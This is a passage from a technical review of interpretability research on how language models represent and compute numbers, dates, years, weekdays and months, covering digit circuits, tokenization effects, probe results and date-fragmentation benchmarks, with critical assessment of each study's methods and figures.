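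The appendix on Gemma 2 9B supports the later description, with one qualification. At the equals sign, where Gemma is about to write the first digit of the answer, the hundreds circuit contains 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer and persists to the last layer. A tens circuit is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks sharply, and there is no units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit checks whether a carry will affect the hundreds digit. They base this partly on *The Lookahead Limitation*, which found that, to allow for a carry, models work out only one digit beyond the one they are about to write.

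Timing could explain much of the contrast with Llama, which needs all three digits of 578 at the equals sign, while Gemma can leave the 7 and the 8 for later steps. The appendix doesn't examine those steps, where Gemma might use separate neurons for tens and units or reuse the same neurons for whichever digit comes next. Gemma also differs from Llama in its training data and architecture, so this comparison cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect.

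### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers solely to add numbers of up to three digits. The models differed only in tokenization, and each had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. The vocabulary contained every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could choose how to tokenize the input and the output separately. For example, one model read 347 as a single token but wrote its answer one digit at a time.

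The main experiment used reversed digits, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. In this order, a model that writes one digit at a time starts with the units, as people do on paper, so it never needs a carry from a digit it hasn't written yet. The table shows average accuracy on 500 held-out problems for the five best checkpoints of each kind.

| | Writes single digits | Writes one token |
|---|---|---|
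| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads one token per number | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how the model writes numbers and hardly on how it reads them. Their training curves support this. When they trained all four kinds of model with the same settings, the two that wrote numbers one digit at a time learned in similar ways, as did the two that wrote each number whole.

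In the table, however, writing single digits raises accuracy by 7.2 points and reading them raises it by 7.5, each averaged over the other factor. Only the model that used whole-number tokens for both input and output was far less accurate than the rest. These accuracies come from the best checkpoints, often trained with different settings, so they show what each kind of model can achieve rather than how easily it learns.

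The probes more clearly support the role of the output. At the equals sign, the models that wrote the result as one token had all three of its digits available by the last layer. In the models that wrote single digits, linear probes could read only the first digit. Probe accuracy for the second and third digits was 10% to 18%, against 10% for guessing, for both ways of reading the input. Training rewards only the prediction of the next token at each step, so it does not directly reward a model that writes single digits for computing the later digits early. Baeumel and colleagues call this the minimal computation hypothesis.

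Circular probes failed to find the result digits in the models that used whole-number tokens on both sides, even though these models solved about 85% of the problems. Baeumel and colleagues infer that these models don't arrange the result digits in circles. Fu and colleagues likewise found no periodic structure when most of the numbers in their six-digit additions were single tokens.

The picture changed when Baeumel and colleagues put the digits back in their ordinary order. The first digit of an answer now depends on digits that come later. In 347 + 285, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the answer is 632 because of a carry from the tens. The models that wrote single digits therefore had to take the later digits into account, and those digits became easier to read:

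| How the model reads numbers | Second digit, reversed | Second digit, ordinary | Third digit, reversed | Third digit, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| One token per number | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Part of this increase could come from the carry alone. The tens digit of the answer tends to be low after a carry into the hundreds and high otherwise. On the study's mix of problems, a probe that detected only the carry could guess the tens digit correctly about 18% of the time. The 29% in the first row is not far above that. The 69% in the second row means that the model had usually computed the tens digit, not just the carry.

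The models in both rows write single digits and solve nearly all the problems, so the results differ because of how the models read the input. The claim that input tokenization hardly matters therefore holds for the probe results with reversed digits, but not for numbers written in the usual order.

Large language models use the same tokenizer for reading and writing, so nobody can repeat this experiment on an existing one. The small models also learned only from the tokens of correct answers. Baeumel and colleagues point out that what a model has to work out before its next token can change when it writes intermediate steps or goes through later stages of training, which may reward a whole solution.

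### Many small rules instead of one method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that a digit circuit contains a collection of shortcuts, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than an orderly procedure for addition. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only problems in which every number was a single token.

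They selected neurons by their effect on the answer. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with the one from another problem and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on an operation. That is a much smaller share than the 60.3% in the digit circuits, partly because the Fisher score selects any neuron that tracks a digit, even if it has little effect on the answer.

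Many of the selected neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the right answer, and together they usually give it the highest score.

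Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A neuron matched a rule if the problems that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. They drew up the list of rules by looking at neurons, and acknowledge that it reflects human ideas of what a rule looks like. To test the rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

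The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found similar rules in the highest-scoring neurons of each digit circuit. The units circuit had a neuron for even results, and the hundreds circuit had one for results from 900 to 999. Each of these rules depends on only one digit. The rule for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens, so it doesn't fit into a single digit circuit. Baeumel and colleagues had also selected neurons for tracking one position, which made single-digit rules more likely to turn up.

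Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions. At least the way a rule affects the output has to differ. Llama 3 has a separate token for each number from 150 to 180, so one neuron can raise all their scores together. Gemma 2 writes 158 one digit at a time, so at the first step a similar neuron could at most raise the score of 1.

### Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

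Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found evidence that it computes with both values and digits. According to the summary in *Modular Arithmetic*, one pathway estimates the size of the answer and another determines its last digit. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in the model that works like a lookup table entry, responding to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promoting outputs ending in 5. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models can also encode both, with a straight line for size and circles for remainders. They propose that those models add by combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

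Lindsey and colleagues also found the addition features active in passages where a sum is only implicit. A feature that only detected the format of a written sum, with its plus and equals signs, would be inactive there, so these features seem to take part in addition more generally.

It is harder to judge whether they depend on the tokenizer, because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's. Levy and Geva mention Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a model with a token for every number up to 999. If that is right and Haiku shares the scheme, a hundred tokens end in 6 and another hundred end in 9. A feature that treated each group alike would have to represent the last digit itself. If Haiku's tokenizer instead splits numbers into single digits, the last token of each number is 6 or 9, and the same feature could be responding to those two tokens.

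## What happens inside a model when a date is cut into fragments?

Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06, so the first two fragments mix digits from different calendar fields. To answer a question about this date, the model has to sort the digits back into month, day and year.

In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia and colleagues measured how much splitting a date into fragments hurts accuracy and looked inside the models for the point where they recover the date. Models answer less accurately when a date is unusual or has no separators. The evidence about what happens inside them is much weaker, because a comparison of two digits could produce the main result.

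### Scoring a cut

The date fragmentation ratio compares a tokenizer's output with an ideal split that keeps the year, month, day and separators whole:

*F* = 0.10 × *S* + 0.10 × *D* + 0.05 × (*N* − *N*₀) + 0.30 × *θ*

*S* is 1 if the tokenizer splits a year, month or day, and *D* is 1 if it loses a separator. *N* is the number of tokens, and *N*₀ is the number in the ideal split. *θ* is the cosine distance between the two splits' token counts, which is 0 if the counts are identical and 1 if the splits have no token in common.

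The ideal split of 10271606 is 10, 27 and 1606. Llama 3 also produces three tokens, but it cuts through the fields and none of its tokens matches:

*F* = 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40

Qwen 2.5 produces eight single digits, five more than the ideal:

*F* = 0.10 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.65

Bhatia and colleagues report 0.40 for Llama 3 and 0.55 for Qwen. The Qwen value is what the formula gives without the penalty for splitting a field. The first OLMo splits the date into 10, 27, 16 and 06, for which the formula gives 0.28 but they report 0.34.

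The ranking is debatable. Qwen gets the worse score even though its tokens never combine digits from two fields, while two of Llama 3's three tokens do. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge they did not rigorously evaluate the metric.

### Accuracy on 6,500 date questions

To compare these scores with performance, they built a benchmark of 6,500 examples by rewriting the dates in existing questions in up to ten formats. It has 3,000 questions about a passage ("Which team did Omid Namazi play for in 06/10/1990?"), 1,500 about whether two strings mean the same date, and 2,000 on date arithmetic.

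Across six model families and four periods, the ratio correlated with accuracy at −0.61. The paper also reports the underlying figures for four of the families. The table gives the tokenizer's ratio followed by the accuracy of the largest model listed.

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.15; 49.5% | 0.14; 62.4% | 0.07; 73.6% | 0.25; 43.5% |
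| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29; 45.3% | 0.28; 48.8% | 0.27; 50.5% | 0.30; 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32; 61.7% | 0.31; 67.9% | 0.22; 70.5% | 0.30; 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.58; 59.0% | 0.55; 64.8% | 0.49; 67.2% | 0.58; 55.7% |

The correlation across these sixteen pairs is 0.03. Most of the −0.61 therefore seems to come from the other two families, Gemma and Phi, which differ from the rest in much more than their tokenizers.

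The OLMo row probably pairs the wrong figures. Its accuracies are for OLMo 2, but its ratios are for a tokenizer that splits 2025 into 20 and 25. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 splits 2002 into 200 and 2, as Llama 3 would. With Llama 3's ratios in that row, the correlation is 0.15, still close to zero.

Within each model, accuracy does peak in 2010–2025, where the ratio is lowest. But models also see recent dates most often in training. Qwen can help separate the two explanations because it splits both 2016 and 2121 into four digits. Qwen2.5 14B still scores 11.5 points lower on future dates than on present ones. Its ratio also rises from 0.49 to 0.58, although the formula should give similar ratios unless the two periods contain different mixes of date formats.

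Even models built for Japanese struggle to calculate with *wareki* dates, which count years by the reigns of Japanese emperors. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) also suggests rarity in training text as a possible reason, along with a bias towards the Gregorian calendar.

An earlier benchmark, *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024), found a different order of periods. People graded twelve models on 190 questions, and the models got 50% right for future dates, 44% for past dates and 35% for present ones. The questions differed between periods, which may explain this order and could also have influenced the later results.

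### Why separators help

Across six date formats, Bhatia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.42 between the ratio *F* and accuracy. Models did better on dates with hyphens or slashes, even though these take more tokens. Llama 3 splits 10271606 into three tokens and 10-27-1606 into six (10, a hyphen, 27, a hyphen, 160 and 6), but *F* is 0.40 for the first and only 0.21 for the second. The separators also appear in the ideal split, so they count as matches, and they stop the tokenizer from joining neighbouring fields.

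Separators also show where each field ends and suggest that the string is a date. They would help in these ways even with a tokenizer like Qwen's, which splits the digits the same way with or without separators. *DateLogicQA* includes an example of a model misreading a date written without them. Asked for the date 7 years and 9 months after 10271446, GPT-4 Turbo answered 10429846 and called it a Unix timestamp, a count of seconds that computers use to store times.

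How familiar the date format is also seems to matter. In the same benchmark, models got 54% right for dates like 23April1616, which has no separators, but only 34% for dates like 113/1616, which means the 113th day of 1616.

The correlation of −0.42 may be unreliable. Of the 36 accuracies by format in *Date Fragments*, 16 match, to two decimal places, results the paper reports elsewhere for something else. These include all six figures for Qwen. One matches its average over the three tasks, two match OLMo 2 7B's accuracies for 2000–2009 and 2010–2025, and three match Qwen2.5 3B's for the first three periods. This looks like a copying error, and it may have affected the correlation.

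### When does a probe recognize equal dates?

To find out where models recover a date from its pieces, Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen 2.5 models pairs of dates in two formats, such as 20160315 and 15/03/2016. Half of the pairs meant the same day. At each layer, a linear probe tried to tell from the vector at the end of the prompt whether the dates were equal. The first layer where it reached 80% accuracy is what they call the tokenization compensation point. (They describe this threshold as "above-chance", but chance is 50%.)

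The next table lists this layer for each model and its depth as a share of all layers. The last column gives the accuracy a probe would reach using only whether the two years started with the same two digits.

| Dates drawn from | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | First two digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–2010 | 12 (50%) | 15 (54%) | 8 (22%) | 4 (14%) | 88% |
| 2010–2025 | never | 16 (57%) | 21 (58%) | 17 (61%) | 50% |
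| 2025–2599 | 12 (50%) | 15 (54%) | 8 (22%) | 4 (14%) | 92% |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models recover dates earlier. For past and future dates, the two larger models reach the threshold sooner, although the 1.5B model needs more layers than the 0.5B model. For dates in 2010–2025, however, the relative depth at which models reach the threshold rises slightly with size.

They attribute the later recognition of present-day dates to the prefix "20", which they say the tokenizer fragments unevenly. But they also report that Qwen splits every number into single digits, so it cuts 2016 (2, 0, 1, 6) and 1606 (1, 6, 0, 6) in the same way.

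The way they built the pairs offers a better explanation. They drew the dates evenly from each period. If *s* is the share of unequal pairs whose years start with the same two digits, a probe that knew only whether those digits matched would reach an accuracy of

1/2 + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1 − *s*/2

Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 share the first two digits of the year about 24% of the time, so a probe that used only those digits would be 88% accurate. For dates from 2025 to 2599, the figures are 17% and 92%. Both accuracies exceed the 80% threshold. Between 2010 and 2025 every year starts with 20, so the probe would be guessing. Adding the third digit would raise its accuracy only to 73%, so to reach the threshold it would need the last digit of the year, the month or the day. The models may therefore pass the test early for past and future dates simply because the unequal pairs there are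 easier to tell apart.

A probe could even succeed without any information about which digits form the day, month or year. In these formats, equal dates contain the same eight digits in a different order, and unequal dates usually don't, so information about which digits recur would be enough.

The test also cannot show that the models are compensating for tokenization, because all four models use the same tokenizer. Showing this would require a comparison with dates tokenized as whole fields. It would also be useful to draw unequal pairs that differ in only one digit, equally often in the year, month and day, for all three periods.

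### Tracing the order of the pieces

Bhatia and colleagues also tried to find the order in which a model combines the fragments of a date. Llama 3 splits 03122025 into 031, 220 and 25. They used two measurements for each fragment and for the final answer. One converts the vector at each position into scores for possible next tokens, to show where the fragment or answer scores highly. The other replaces an input token with an unrelated one and records how far the probability of the fragment or answer falls. They combined these measurements into a score for each possible order and kept the highest-scoring one.

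Bhatia and colleagues conclude that models combine date fragments in a flexible order that depends on the format. For most of the 100 date strings they tested, in six formats, the highest-scoring path did not run from year to month to day. But their score gives extra points to paths that run from left to right through the prompt, which puts year-first paths at a disadvantage when the date starts with the day. The method may therefore have produced part of the result. They state that they did not evaluate the method for reasoning about time.

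Researchers can check such an account by disabling the components it identifies. *Temporal Token Matters* (2026) did this for a related task, deciding the order of events. It found a small set of attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens) that influenced the answers, then switched heads off and changed how strongly they attended to particular tokens. Some of these heads attended to words about time and others to separators. Adjusting their attention improved the model's answers, which is much better evidence that these heads contribute to the answers.

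### Five languages and three calendars

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 follow-up by Bhatia and colleagues, compared date fragmentation with the way models represent years internally. The researchers translated 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They wrote the dates in four formats per language, some of them in the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. This produced 15,000 questions, which they gave to 19 models for a total of 285,000 answers.

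The multilingual date fragmentation ratio has the same four terms as the original, with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues derived the weights from five students' ratings of how badly 100 tokenized dates were broken up. The new score correlates with the ratings at 0.89, versus 0.81 for the original. But the students rated how broken the dates looked to them, which may differ from how hard the dates are for a model.

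The published scores also don't follow from the formula. For Qwen's eight digits in 10271606, the formula gives 1.2, above the stated maximum of 1. GPT-4 splits every four-digit year, which should add at least 0.2, but its average score for German dates is 0.12.

In date arithmetic, models whose tokenizers fragmented dates more were less accurate in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but the correlation was weak in English (−0.17). Bhatia and colleagues then fitted a regression to all the answers, with a separate baseline for each question and model. The table shows its coefficients for an increase of one standard deviation.

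| Languages | Fragmentation | Linearity of years |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Hausa | −0.126 | not the stronger predictor |
| English, German and Chinese | 0.009 | 0.087 |

If the regression is linear, as its form suggests, a coefficient of −0.126 means that accuracy in Arabic and Hausa falls by 12.6 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in fragmentation.

Fragmentation cannot explain why models do worse in Hausa than in English, because every tokenizer in the study fragments ordinary Gregorian dates less in Hausa. The Llama 3 tokenizer has a fragmentation ratio of 0.12 in Hausa and 0.34 in English, yet Llama 3.1 8B answers 41% of the Hausa questions correctly and 67% of the English ones.

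For Hausa dates, the calendar might account for part of the effect. Llama 3's ratio rises from 0.12 for Gregorian dates to 0.30 for Islamic ones, which use different month names and probably occur less often in its training text. The regression has no term for calendar or format, so its estimate of the effect of cutting dates into fragments could include the difficulty of an unfamiliar calendar.

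The division of languages by resource level is also coarse. Bhatia and colleagues count Arabic as low-resource alongside Hausa, but the web corpus they use as a guide has 28 gigabytes of Arabic, 0.3 of Hausa and 47 of Chinese. They acknowledge that two languages are too few for general conclusions.

Some of the accuracies are also odd. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B have identical scores in all five languages. Qwen3 14B averages 17%, while the smaller Qwen3 4B averages 42%, so something other than skill with dates, perhaps the answer format, must have affected the scores.

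### What does a straight line of years add?

The linearity score is the *R*² of the linear readout of years from 1990 to 2024. A lookup of the decade alone would score 0.928, as calculated earlier.

The readout also has too few data points for the size of the vectors. Bhatia and colleagues averaged each year's vectors over several contexts, which leaves 35 vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions each. An ordinary linear regression could fit them exactly, as with Cacioli's probe on 26 numbers, and *R*² would be 1 for every model whether or not the years lay in order.

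The reported scores can't all be 1, because they vary enough between models to correlate with accuracy. Some restriction on the fit or some test on unseen years must have produced this variation, but the paper describes neither. Without that information, a high score could mean that the years form a line, or only that the readout was flexible enough to fit them. Holding out whole decades would give a more meaningful score.

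There are also far fewer independent measurements than 285,000. Linearity appears to have one value per model and language, so 19 models in English, German and Chinese give 57 values. Better training could increase both linearity and accuracy without either causing the other.

Comparing languages within one model is more informative. In Qwen3's later layers, the years form a nearly straight path for English, German and Chinese, but a curved cluster for Hausa. The tokenizer splits 2016 into the same four digits in all of these languages, so it cannot be the cause of the difference. The surrounding language seems to affect how the model represents a year, although the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of vectors with many more dimensions.

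Bhatia and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational. A model can answer a date question correctly by comparing digits, recalling a familiar string or combining the fields into one representation of the day. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these methods, but a causal intervention can. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo 2 7B, at the last token of a year, that influences whether the model continues "In 1960 there" with "was" or "will". Swapping the value along this direction between two years swapped the tense. A similar test on 10271606 could replace whatever encodes October with its counterpart from a date in March, then check whether the model's answer about the month changes while its answers about the day and year stay the same.

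## Which findings about years, months and weekdays survive the objection?

Many well-known findings about time in language models involve strings shorter than a full date, such as a year, a month, a weekday or a person's name. They all face the objection that the model may be tracking particular tokens rather than time.

Of the four findings below, only the GPT-2 circuit for comparing years clearly depends on how the tokenizer splits years. Digit splitting explains little of the other three: dates that probes recover from names, circular representations of weekdays and months, and a theory that derives such circles from word statistics. Later experiments have nonetheless narrowed what we can conclude from some of these findings.

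### A greater-than circuit for two-digit tokens

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts that break off partway through a year, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and looked at which two digits it would write next. Any number above 32 is a sensible answer.

They had to choose the years to suit the tokenizer. GPT-2 splits 1732 into 17 and 32, but 1700 is a single token, so in ordinary text the model never sees 17 followed by 00. Years in the twentieth century are mostly single tokens too. Hanna and colleagues excluded every single-token year and scored the model by

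probability of an end year above 32 − probability of 32 or below

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on this score.

To find the parts responsible, they changed the start year in each sentence to 1701 and fed this version to chosen parts of the model while the rest received the original. A part that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, which makes the answers worse. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy the 32 to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward layers after them raise the scores of larger two-digit tokens. The score was still 72.7% when only the circuit received the original sentence, but it fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received it, which means the model favoured wrong years.

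This is good causal evidence, but the circuit isn't specific to years. It also accounted for 88.9% of the model's performance on sentences about a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". It was also wrongly active when the prompt described a war that lasted "from the year 732 BC to the year 7". GPT-2 still favoured numbers above 32, although years BC count down.

It is also unclear whether the circuit represents how large the numbers are. The vectors entering the feed-forward layers were ordered by year, but removing the linear information about the year from the attention heads' output only lowered the score to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues point out that the feed-forward layers could hold a memorized list of larger tokens for each start year.

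The greater-than circuit, as described, cannot carry over to tokenizers that split years differently. Llama 3 splits 1732 into 173 and 2. To name a later year, it must first produce a token of 173 or higher, and the last digit matters only if that token is 173. Gemma 2 must compare years one digit at a time. Even in GPT-2, the year 1939 has no separate token 39 for the attention heads to copy. Other models may well use a similar method, but this finding depends on the tokenizer, and "greater-than for two-digit tokens" would be a more accurate label than "greater-than for years".

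### Dates from names without digits

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, avoided most of this problem by using text that seldom contains a date. They ran three kinds of names through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the vector at the last token:

- 37,539 historical figures, to predict the year of death (1000 BC to AD 2000)
- 31,321 songs, films and books with their creators, to predict the release date (1950 to 2020)
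- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines, to predict the publication date (2010 to 2020)

"Dante Alighieri" has no digits, so how the tokenizer splits digits cannot explain why a probe places him in the right century. Some titles and headlines contain numbers, but most of the result must come from something else.

Spelling is one possibility. A name ending in "of Castile" suggests the Middle Ages, even to someone who has never heard of the person. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such cues predict the same dates, using groups of two to four neighbouring characters and no language model. The next table compares this baseline with Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. The last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score is closed by the larger model's probe.

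| Dataset | R², spelling only | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B | Share of remaining distance, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 54% |

Spelling therefore explains much of the score for historical figures and headlines but little of it for songs, films and books. The 7B model covers only 21% of the remaining distance for headlines. A better spelling baseline could lower all these shares but would still miss some cues, such as how often a name appears in the model's training text.

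Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised another objection. A model might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each century, and the probe could learn which year to assign to each, in which case the model would have no timeline of its own. To check, they trained the probe without a whole century of historical figures, a decade of artworks or a year of headlines, then tested it on the missing period. For each item, they measured the error as the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own predicted date was. Random guesses would give an error of 50%. In Llama 2 70B, the error rose only from 11.5% to 11.9% for historical figures, from 10.5% to 12.2% for artworks and from 18.2% to 20.0% for headlines.

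Separate features for each century or decade are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although Gurnee and Tegmark note that features covering other periods still could. A spelling baseline might also do well on a century left out of training, because naming customs often last more than a century. Garg used the original split between training and test data, so the baseline has not yet been tested this way.

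The way the tokenizer splits words may still matter. Writing the names in capitals, which usually changes their tokens, made the probes less accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that capitals interfere with how the model reassembles a name from its pieces. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name reduced accuracy more.

This finding survives the objection about digits. The evidence that the models encode more information than can be inferred from the spelling is strongest for artworks, where Garg's baseline is weakest.

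### Circles of weekdays, months and years

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for the weekdays and months but reported none for the years.

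The tokenizer could explain why the years are missing in Mistral. Unlike GPT-2's tokenizer, Mistral's splits 1964 into single digits, so an SAE for Mistral is never trained on one token that stands for the whole year. But Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on only three of Mistral's layers and could have missed a circle in another layer.

Weekdays are safer from this objection. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, report that all seven are single tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, so the circle can't result from where the tokenizer splits the words or how many tokens it produces. But each weekday has its own token, so a probe can learn where to put each one.

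For their causal tests, Engels and colleagues used a probe that mapped the five main components of the vectors to a circle. The seven weekday points span at most six dimensions, so a probe with five components is very flexible. If the vectors differed only by weekday, the probe would fit the days to a circle in random order with an average R² of 5/6, or 0.83. For twelve months, the average would be 5/11, or 0.45. The calendar order in the SAE groups is better evidence because the grouping did not use the calendar.

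The researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, so the models use the information in the circle to identify the starting day or month.

Having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it, though:

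| Model | Weekday problems correct, of 49 | Month problems correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

### Do models rotate the circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps around the circle, as one might expect.

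Their best evidence comes from copying the relevant part of a vector from a month problem into an ordinary addition problem. Llama then wrote the sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high) and never wrote a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September but produced different numbers, which could not have happened if the model had only moved around a circle of twelve months.

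In Llama, the same 28 neurons in layer 18 perform much of the computation for adding months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. At the position where Llama produces its answer, the circular representation of months or weekdays appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

Engels and colleagues called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues' results support a smaller role, in which the circle helps identify August and a general adding mechanism does the calculation. This mechanism works for the word "August" as well as for digits, so it does more than detect particular number tokens.

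This finding may still depend on the tokenizer indirectly, because a model that writes 14 one digit at a time may not have the complete sum ready to convert to February. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

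Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

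The space between weekdays doesn't seem to represent the time of day. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

The seven weekday tokens could have caused this pattern by themselves, because the output includes a score for each of them. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the scores for weekday names and abbreviations, the pattern weakened but did not disappear, so the tokens account for part of the effect. The finding about weekday order survives the objection, but the claim about continuous time does not.

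### How word counts produce a circle

Single-token words can still form a pattern because of how often people use them, but frequency alone is unlikely to cause these circles, since it would arrange the months by how common they are. Karkada and colleagues showed that patterns in which words appear near each other are enough to produce a circle of months.

They start from a score that compares how often two words appear close together with how often they would by chance:

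*M*(*i*, *j*) ≈ log[*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))]

Here *P*(*i*) is the frequency of word *i* and *P*(*i*, *j*) is how often *i* and *j* occur near each other. Dividing by the words' individual frequencies largely removes the effect of some months being more common than others.

Now suppose the score depends only on the number of months between *i* and *j*, so that March and May score the same as August and October. We can write it as *C*(*i* − *j*). If we multiply the table of scores by a wave that completes one cycle a year, we get the same wave back, only rescaled:

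*C*(*i* − 1) cos(2π × 1/12) + … + *C*(*i* − 12) cos(2π × 12/12) = *λ* cos(2π*i*/12)

The matching sine wave has the same factor *λ*. Word embedding methods such as word2vec roughly keep the patterns with the largest factors. Months close together in the year tend to appear together in text, which gives slow waves the largest factors. The two main coordinates for month *i* are then

√(*λ*/6) × (cos(2π*i*/12), sin(2π*i*/12))

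The months are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the same argument gives them an open, rippled curve.

Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings built from Wikipedia. They split the text at spaces, which makes 1776 a single word, so the curve of years doesn't require a tokenizer that cuts numbers into pieces. A linear probe could also read the year from these embeddings, so a linear timeline in a language model could come partly from the same word statistics.

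The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all information about which months occur together. Other words are seasonal too, with "ski" appearing more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". The twelve months and ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work in their place.

The theory also describes the vectors inside Gemma 2 2B fairly well, but tokenization visibly affects them. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits, and the model's vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar because the years end in the same digits. For US states, the strongest pattern separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because it reflected tokenization rather than geography.

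The circle of months reflects the time of year, as the experiment with seasonal words shows. But word2vec has one fixed vector per word and cannot work out which month comes six months after August. The circle is evidence that a model has learned which months belong together, and showing how the model calculates with them requires causal tests like Feucht and colleagues'.

### Other ways of writing the same time

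Few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing whether a year feature also responds to years written in words or in other calendars.

Van Adrichem and colleagues checked whether the direction that controls the choice between "was" and "will" after a year is specific to years. They wrote the prompt in capitals ("IN 1960 THERE") and, in another test, took the replacement vector from phrases such as "In Amsterdam, there". They conclude that the direction is specific to year-like inputs. But capitals leave the digits of the year unchanged, so the capitalized prompt doesn't test whether the result holds when the year is written or split into tokens differently.

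Bhatia and colleagues used three date formats for their linear readout of years. In English, the year appears as the same four digits in all three, so a lookup based on those digits would work equally well for each.

Štefánik and colleagues applied their probe for numbers to the names of weekdays and months. All its errors fell on the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, so they suspect that the probe cannot handle the value zero. Without the reversed lists, the January errors could have looked like a gap in the models' knowledge.

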